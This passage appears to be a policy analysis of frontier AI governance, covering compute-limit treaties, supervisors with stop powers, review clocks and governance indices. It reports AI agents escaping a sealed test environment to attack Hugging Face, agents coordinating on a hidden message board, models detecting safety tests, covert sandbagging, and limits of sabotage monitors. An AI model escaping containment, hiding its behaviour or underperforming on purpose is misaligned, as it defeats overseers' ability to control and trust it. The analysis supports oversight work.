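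Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence but let people keep using today's safe AI applications. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations would be illegal, and anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to declare the training and accept monitoring. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. It would prohibit even new models trained with far fewer operations than GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵.

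Inspectors cannot directly see how many operations a cluster performs, so they would count chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second but in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Small groups of chips could therefore stay in universities and offices without much danger.

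Hidden chips are a much bigger problem. At the same rate, 10,000 unregistered H100s could break the limit in three days. The central estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Inspectors would have to trace chips already sold as well as watch the factories that make new ones. The treaty would also let them visit suspicious sites at short notice and would protect whistleblowers.

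Counting chips would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match GPT-4 in just under three years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. This is the most intrusive part of their plan and the hardest to verify, since researchers can work out an idea on a whiteboard.

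Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions. In extreme cases, members could sabotage or disable a data centre, including one in a country outside the agreement. That might deter cheating, but a mistaken accusation could cause the kind of war the treaty is supposed to help prevent.

Scher and colleagues believed their plan would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it in 2025. They acknowledged that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist. Both problems matter more a year later, now that open-weight models can break into a web browser.

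### The missile treaty of 1987

Arms control is the usual precedent for such plans. Kazim recounts that the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory when it signed the SALT I agreements with the United States in 1972, so each side monitored the other's weapons with its own satellites and other technology.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. American inspectors permanently monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

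Inspectors monitored the Votkinsk missile factory because it legally made a long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. They measured and scanned what left the factory without learning everything that happened inside. Data centres pose a similar problem because the same equipment can do both permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors could count chips and record electricity use and network traffic without copying the AI model.

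The comparison fails in several ways, though. Someone can copy a finished model onto a few disks, whereas a missile is large and exists in one place. Inspectors can identify a missile by its dimensions, but they cannot tell what a data centre is computing from its electricity bill. AI also becomes twice as easy to build every eight months, which was not true of missiles. And private companies own most frontier AI and want to sell it to everyone, while the missiles belonged to governments.

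Cheating also mattered less in 1987. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. If superintelligence is as powerful as Lifland fears, one secret project could decide almost everything, and inspectors would need to catch nearly all cheating. They could miss more under a limit that only slows progress from very fast to fairly fast.

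The missile treaty also did not last. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied. An AI agreement that runs until 2040 would need inspections throughout.

### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but reached no agreement. That November, the two countries' presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, around the time of a state visit hosted by President Trump, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed these steps and the encouragement of further cooperation.

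A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If runaway American agents attacked a Chinese power company, for instance, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But they would first have to know that the agents were American, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to connect its own agents to the breach. A hotline also wouldn't limit AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit nuclear arms in SALT I.

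Any limit would also have to be acceptable to both the United States and China. A treaty that froze AI at today's level would leave American companies with the better models, so China might demand something in return, most obviously chips. The United States could offer to loosen its export controls, but Amodei relies on those controls to protect the American lead.

### Evidence that slowing down helps

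OpenAI and Anthropic have both postponed training and acknowledged the competitive disadvantage, which shows that companies can slow down. It is not yet clear whether the delays made anyone safer or whether rivals would match them.

There is some indirect evidence that time can help. Britain's AI Security Institute found one model's safeguards far harder to get around than those of a model released six months before, so developers can evidently make progress against misuse within months. The result is little evidence of progress on alignment, since a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

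Biologists' self-restraint over genetic research in the 1970s is an encouraging precedent. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on safety rules, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. The halt was short, had a clear purpose and seems to have held. But the field was small, publicly funded and years away from large profits, whereas AI companies have investors who expect enormous returns.

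Almost everything else rests on argument. Lifland's estimates of delay come from a model of the future, and Amodei's belief that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk is an expert's judgement. Neither can show how much safety research a month of delay would produce. Companies might also use the time to find better ways to train the next model, then advance faster when the delay ends.

Anthropic's current delay could provide a little evidence. The company has said the time is for better protecting its model weights and improving alignment. It could state in advance which weaknesses it intends to fix, including any "review debt" (unresolved safety questions carried over from earlier models). METR could then report in January how many Anthropic had fixed and whether it was willing to wait longer to fix the rest.

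## What must be in place, and how to test whether governance is keeping pace

If METR finds in January that Anthropic has not finished its safety work, Anthropic alone will decide whether to wait longer. Most outside checks on AI companies similarly allow outsiders to look, warn and publish, but leave the decision to the company.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations give control to AI, rather than AI taking it from people. They do so one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. The paper therefore separates technical control, meaning that someone could monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which depends on people being in a position to decide to do so. A kill switch provides technical control, but it is of little use if the person beside it doesn't know what the system is doing or would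 lose their job for pressing it.

By their definition, people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or reverse that decision while doing so can still change the outcome. They must also be held accountable if they fail to act. Having only some of these abilities is not enough. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board and could have ended the run, but let it continue.

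### What counts as an answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check the result?

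Companies often answer questions like these without revealing much, so the paper sets four requirements. An answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that someone else could measure, and identify a stop that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A company that has never stopped anything can still meet the last requirement by admitting it.

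"Our safety committee carefully reviews every model" fails on all four. An acceptable answer might be that since 1 March Ana Ruiz has been able to halt any internal test, that she has reviewed 40 decisions and changed six after a colleague objected, and that she halted a practice run in May while outside observers watched. (Ruiz and her numbers are invented.)

The six changed decisions are more informative than the number of stops, because many stops could mean either that a supervisor is alert or that the work they review is bad. Changed decisions show that objections had an effect, though managers could inflate this number by submitting flawed proposals for others to correct.

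Each answer should have a written record, completed before the decision takes effect, of who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo it. The public should see a summary, but the names of objectors should stay confidential. If something goes wrong, reviewers should judge whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Judging only by results would encourage people to avoid difficult cases, as when a surgeon keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

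AI agents need an entry too, because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on to other work. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. An agent that pays a firm's bills might stop on 31 March unless its owner renewed it.

The paper makes a good case that these conditions are necessary, but it has no evidence that the proposed measures would work at an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that their fifty historical precedents, from football referees to the tribunes of Rome, are illustrations. Three of the four researchers also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

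### Evaluators and supervisors

An evaluator examines a system and reports on it, while a supervisor can also stop it. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan leaves out three things bank supervisors have. First, the bank cannot cut off their pay in a dispute. Second, they have a sequence of measures, known to everyone in advance, that escalates from a question to a warning to an order. Third, they can ultimately act, for instance by freezing a product or withdrawing a licence.

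The AI equivalent would be a team with the same access as an employee, paid from a fund that all the companies pay into. It could halt any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a set amount of computation, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. Whoever holds this power would not report to the chief executive.

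For any such arrangement, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic can ask it to leave.

All of this can begin without a new law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its own members when rumours spread about them. It published what it found and suspended or expelled those that failed, and legislation came later. AI companies could agree by contract to similar examinations, but they have less reason to. A run on one bank could spread to its neighbours within days, so sound banks wanted to expose weak ones, whereas an AI company may gain customers when a rival gets into trouble.

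The US government has already slowed the release of an AI model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 preview to trusted partners at the government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. The public release followed on 9 July, two days before agents in an internal test began breaking into Hugging Face. The supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* would have power over tests as well as releases.

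Formal powers are not enough if a regulator doesn't use them, as Credit Suisse showed. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over the bank and had voiced concerns about it for years. By its own later count, it carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022, which led to 382 demands for action, 113 of them about high or critical risks. It never used its strongest powers, and in March 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

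One reason for such hesitation is that closing a giant bank can set off the crisis a supervisor wants to prevent. A supervisor of a leading AI company would face a similar problem if hospitals and payment systems ran on its models. The middle of the ladder therefore matters most, because a supervisor can halt one test run without interrupting those services. FINMA could not impose fines. After the collapse, it asked for that power and for rules that make named managers responsible. Britain has had such rules for banks since 2016, and in 2018 regulators used them to fine the chief executive of Barclays £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

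Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that someone else can review them. Such records would have given FINMA's critics something to examine before 2023.

### Two clocks

A supervisor with every power can still act too late, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish two durations for each generation of models. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose scope it set in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained. They chose "check" over "understand" because a team can complete a list of checks but might never fully understand a model.

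An adequate review need not, in principle, take less time than training. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore reject the idea that danger begins when checking takes longer than building. The length of a review also does not determine its quality.

Comparing build time with checking time is even less reliable when projects overlap. Suppose a company takes nine months to build each generation but runs three projects at once, so it finishes one every three months. If each check takes five months, checking looks faster than building, yet a new generation arrives before the team has finished checking the last. A company that builds in three months and checks in five looks worse by this comparison, but it is safer if it waits for each check to finish before starting the next model.

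The main concern is review debt, the unresolved questions carried from one generation into the next. The paper asks each company to publish a rule stating what it must complete before its next major step, such as particular tests or the investigation of an incident. The clocks then show how much pressure the rule is under.

Over one year, the company runs overlapping projects and finishes a generation every three months. Each check occupies one team for five months.

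| Generation ready | Next generation ready | Check ends, one team | Check ends, two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 April | 1 June | 1 June |
| 1 April | 1 July | 1 November | 1 September |
| 1 July | 1 October | 1 April, next year | 1 December |
| 1 October | 1 January, next year | 1 September, next year | 1 March, next year |

Four generations need 20 months of checking. One team can do 12 months of that work in a year, so it ends the year with eight months of checking left, and each check finishes further behind schedule than the one before.

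With two teams there is no backlog, because each team is free when its next model arrives. But every check still ends two months after the next generation is ready. If the January model helped to build the April one, its flaws could have spread before anyone found them.

If a check takes *c* months and a new generation arrives every *g* months, the company needs at least *c*/*g* teams to avoid a backlog. However many teams there are, each check ends at least *c* − *g* months after the next generation arrives. To remove that delay, the company has to shorten the checks or space out the generations. More people can shorten some checks by dividing up the work, but a check that requires watching an agent's behaviour over a month will always take at least a month.

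Extra staff do shorten the wait. Suppose the company may not release a model until the check of the previous one is complete. With one team, the April model waits two months, the July model four and the October model six. With two teams, each waits two months, and the company can still release a model every three months. A stricter rule that also stopped the company from using an unchecked model to build the next one would cause longer delays.

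Companies could cheat by starting the building clock late, narrowing the review, or calling the review complete before the team understood its findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have the supervisor keep both clocks and the raw records behind them. Until there is a supervisor, companies would have to time themselves.

The clocks are a proposal from October 2026 with no track record, but we can compare them with some real figures. METR took eleven weeks over its autumn assessment of Anthropic, an unusually long visit. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators often get much less time than they need, so they can find obvious weaknesses but can't design and debug thorough tests. A model can also change significantly in the 20 working days before release, so evaluators may spend their time on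 a version that the public never uses.

### The calendar test

Outsiders can run another test without access to any company, by comparing the date a legal duty begins with the date forecasters expect the capability it addresses. The forecasts here are the AI Futures Project's from November 2026.

| Capability | When | Relevant duty | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into outside systems | Happened in July 2026 | Incident reports to California and New York, if the definitions apply | January 2026 and January 2027 |
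| AI that could replace a company's human researchers | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method | New York's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | January 2027 |
| The same | The same | Illinois' yearly outside audits | January 2028 |
| AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | None in these state laws | No date |
| AI that builds its successors without people intervening | No agreed date | Amodei's proposed speed limit | Not law |

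Under three of the project's four methods, the superhuman researcher arrives before the first Illinois audits, which begin on January 1, 2028. The project's forecasters also in effect give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before that date. Thomas Kwa forecasts automated AI research around 2032, about four years after the audits begin.

A legislature can act without deciding who is right. If it thinks there is even a one-in-three chance that audits will start too late, it can consider starting them a year earlier. That would probably require some money and a rush to find auditors, which is a modest burden compared with having no audits during the most important year.

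A duty also takes time to do any good after it starts. Illinois' audits could begin in January 2028 and produce their first findings months later.

The same test can be applied to past events. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four months later, Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary block under existing privacy law. China's rules for generative AI took effect eight and a half months after the release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began after 32 months, and the Commission could enforce them only after 44. A faster response isn't necessarily a better one, and Italy lifted its block within weeks. But the comparison suggests that a government can respond much faster if it already has broad legal powers.

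Politicians could game the calendar test by giving an empty duty an early date. New York's disclosure statement, which consists mostly of names and addresses, would do well on the test. People can also choose whichever forecast suits them. So the test can show that a duty will probably come too late, but not that a timely one will be useful.

### Where the rules break

Finding out whether rules would work requires trying them on cases their writers did not have in mind. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tests 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios in which AI gradually takes over a familiar activity. In one set, an AI system helps a student with a lecture, then attends in the student's place, then represents the student in an appeal.

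For each case, Poudyal asked whether the documents recognised the situation, gave someone the authority and criteria to decide it, agreed with one another, told the people affected what to do, protected their rights, and provided for revising the rules. The method does not average these scores, so excellent privacy rules do not make up for a case that nobody can decide.

| What the AI does | Cases with a workable route to a decision |
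|---|---|
| Helps a person | 16 of 25 |
| Carries out a delegated task | 4 of 25 |
| Acts on its own authority | 0 of 25 |

The documents never directly contradicted one another, and they always named someone to ask. In 50 of the 55 unresolved cases, though, that person had no adequate criteria or procedure for deciding. For example, a student might be told to "consult the faculty" when the faculty had no adequate guidance on how to answer.

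This result probably overstates the problem somewhat. Poudyal tested public documents, not what staff do, and sensible people often improvise. One researcher wrote the scenarios, scored the cases and checked the scores, so a second scorer might have reached different results. The thresholds were also deliberately strict.

The method would suit AI companies. An examiner could ask who may stop a model that suggests code, and on what grounds, then ask the same about an agent that runs experiments overnight and finally about an agent that launches training runs by itself. For the ExploitGym alert, the examiner would have asked what criteria the on-call staff had for letting a run continue.

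A company that knew the scenarios in advance could write a paragraph for each and change nothing else. New scenarios and unannounced drills would help prevent this. For example, an examiner could phone the responsible person at three on a Sunday morning and time how long it takes to stop a practice run.

### Triggers and buffers

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework to help ministries, courts and other public bodies prepare responses before they need them. A public body would monitor what AI can do, sort its uses of AI by risk and by how easily it could reverse a mistake, and rely on several safeguards at once. It would also plan how staff should work with each system and set "if-then" triggers. For example, a tax office might let AI send routine letters, but go back to having staff approve each one if it found two serious errors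 in a month.

Xavier suggests reviewing the arrangements every three or six months. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold between quarterly reviews and 2.8-fold between half-yearly ones. The triggers therefore have to work between reviews, which requires timely data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics that companies, governments and outside groups could collect on how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects human oversight.

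An agency could stop looking for errors, or set its triggers so high that nothing ever reached them. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework empirically. The framework shows how to organise a response but not where an agency should set its triggers.

Bank regulators have long used numerical limits. Under Basel III, the international standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital to absorb losses. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes similar "buffers" for the models that AI companies use internally. Riskier models would need stronger isolation, more testing and slower deployment, with three numbers setting the requirements.

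Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

risk = training computation × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that has an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 scores 4 × 10²⁵. If the company seals the model in a test environment, reducing the model's reach to 0.01, the score is 50 times lower.

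The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposedly in a sealed environment, so a score based on their intended reach would have been very low on the day they broke out. Mehta would set a minimum reach for capable models and recalculate the score when reach changes, but these agents extended their own reach without the company knowing.

The relative scale can also miss increases in autonomy across the whole industry. If every company doubled the autonomy of its agents, the leading agent would still score 1. Mehta partly makes up for this with an additional index that tracks dangerous-capability tests and results on standard agent tasks. When the whole industry speeds up, the index would prompt regulators to consider stricter requirements, which they could relax when progress slows.

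Mehta's second number, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours experts spend attacking a model to find its weaknesses, weighted by their independence and access. Suppose company staff with full access spend 1,000 hours. With an independence weight of 0.3, those hours count as 300. Outsiders with an independence weight of 1 spend 200 hours but can only send the model questions. Mehta's illustration gives that level of access a weight of 0.2, so their hours count as 40. With full access, they would count as 200. A company can therefore raise its total by giving outsiders more access, but it could also do so by paying people to repeat attacks that no longer work.

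The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and during long tasks. A model that recognised the tests could score well without being any safer.

Banks also understate their risks by choosing favourable assumptions in their own calculations. Regulators responded by setting a floor, so a bank's own method can no longer bring its risk total below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI, with companies publishing both their own figure and the standard one.

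Mehta reports no experiments, only plans for a pilot and for exercises that would time people's responses to a simulated incident. Mehta also takes seriously the objection that precise-looking ratios could give false assurance. Bank capital appears in accounts that someone can audit, and a central bank can lend to a bank whose buffers fail, but AI has nothing comparable.

### What published indices count

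Indices of AI governance already exist, unlike the clocks and buffers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries have fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Only around a quarter have such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling how AI is deployed and what it has permission to do.

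The index is useful evidence of where countries have started, and it fits with how slowly warnings arrived in 2026. But it scores documented arrangements rather than results, so a government could improve its score by publishing a procedure nobody uses. Australia had an address for security tips, but at first nobody there read OpenAI's warning about Medicare.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) assesses whether a country's rules are in force, whom they reach and whether anyone can enforce them. Countries therefore gain less from empty announcements, though an enforceable rule can still fail to reduce harm. A comparison of governance metrics in *The Moral Check* (2026) finds the same weakness across the field, with strong evidence on whether organisations complete their paperwork and file audits on time but weak evidence on whether this prevents harm.

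Counting harm directly is difficult too. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that two large databases recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, while the share of surveyed businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The policies may not have helped, incidents may have grown more slowly than AI use, or people may have become better at reporting them. A good reporting law would also raise the count, because more incidents would be reported.

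Indices of companies have a similar blind spot. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Anthropic came top, but AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole fell short on existential threats. The index came out days before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not yet disclosed its agents' message boards, so experts working from public documents could not have taken them into account.

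Detailed scoring at least shows where companies' promises are vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company's framework scored 75% for describing in words the safeguards it requires before deployment, but 0% for setting measurable thresholds for its security controls. A company can raise the second score only by committing to numbers, which outsiders can later hold it to.

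People most want an index to show whether harm is growing faster than the ability to control it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a "Governance Tractability Test" for this, under which governance is working if audits, attacks by testers and incident reports reliably reduce harm. A companion test is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. The paper gives no measurements for either test. Both would need comparable figures on harm over several years, which the incident databases do not yet provide.

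### Systems that hide their behaviour

A sceptic could object that none of these tests can show a system is safe if it hides what it is doing. This is already a practical problem. In early December, the news feed AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* carried an item from The Decoder on OpenAI's finding that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A robustness score based on such tests could rise even as the models became less safe.

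A test can reveal failure even though, as the sceptic says, no score proves safety. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was covertly underperforming by describing matched tasks in different ways. To avoid detection, the model would have had to behave the same way under both descriptions.

Companies can also test their monitors by having a red team plant acts of sabotage in ordinary work. Even if a monitor caught all of 20 planted acts, its true miss rate for sabotage of that kind could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A capable model might also think of sabotage that the red team did not, so the result sets no limit on what the model could get past the monitor.

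Some measures depend less on a model's honesty. Stop drills test people, and the two clocks time them. Expiry dates and narrow permissions limit an agent whether or not it is honest, as long as the computers enforcing them are secure. That condition failed at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues state that their proposals assume working containment, monitoring and shutdown. If a model can defeat all three, a named person in charge will not help.

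One useful rule in their proposals for such cases is that anyone who says a system is safe should also say what would show that it is not. A company that cannot name any such observation has a weak case for giving the system more freedom.

### The cost of false alarms

The opposite worry is that alarms would constantly interrupt useful work. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a threshold set too low disrupts safe work and one set too high lets danger through, and no rule can replace judgement in choosing the threshold.

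False alarms will be common whenever real problems are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a week and ten of them do something seriously wrong. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100 agents, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. If every alarm stopped all the company's work, work would stop about 16 times a day and staff would soon switch the monitor off. If each alarm instead pauses only the flagged agent for a day while someone looks, the false alarms delay about 1% of the agents.

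The length of an emergency stop matters as much as the threshold for triggering it. Under the rules that Rosenbacke and colleagues sketch, an emergency stop would be short, only an independent body could extend it, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to give their name and reasons. A longer stop would need stronger evidence, and the company could argue its case before losing months of work.

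Stock exchanges have tried good and bad versions of this. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed the same day each time. China introduced a tighter system in January 2016, with a pause at 5% and a full stop for the day at 7%. Both limits were reached on the first day, and again three days later. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, which made the falls worse. Regulators suspended the system that week.

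Mehta warns that if stricter rules apply only after a capability milestone, AI companies may race to get past it first or conceal how close they are. Mehta proposes tightening most controls gradually, in line with recent progress, and keeping sudden restrictions for dangerous capabilities defined in advance.
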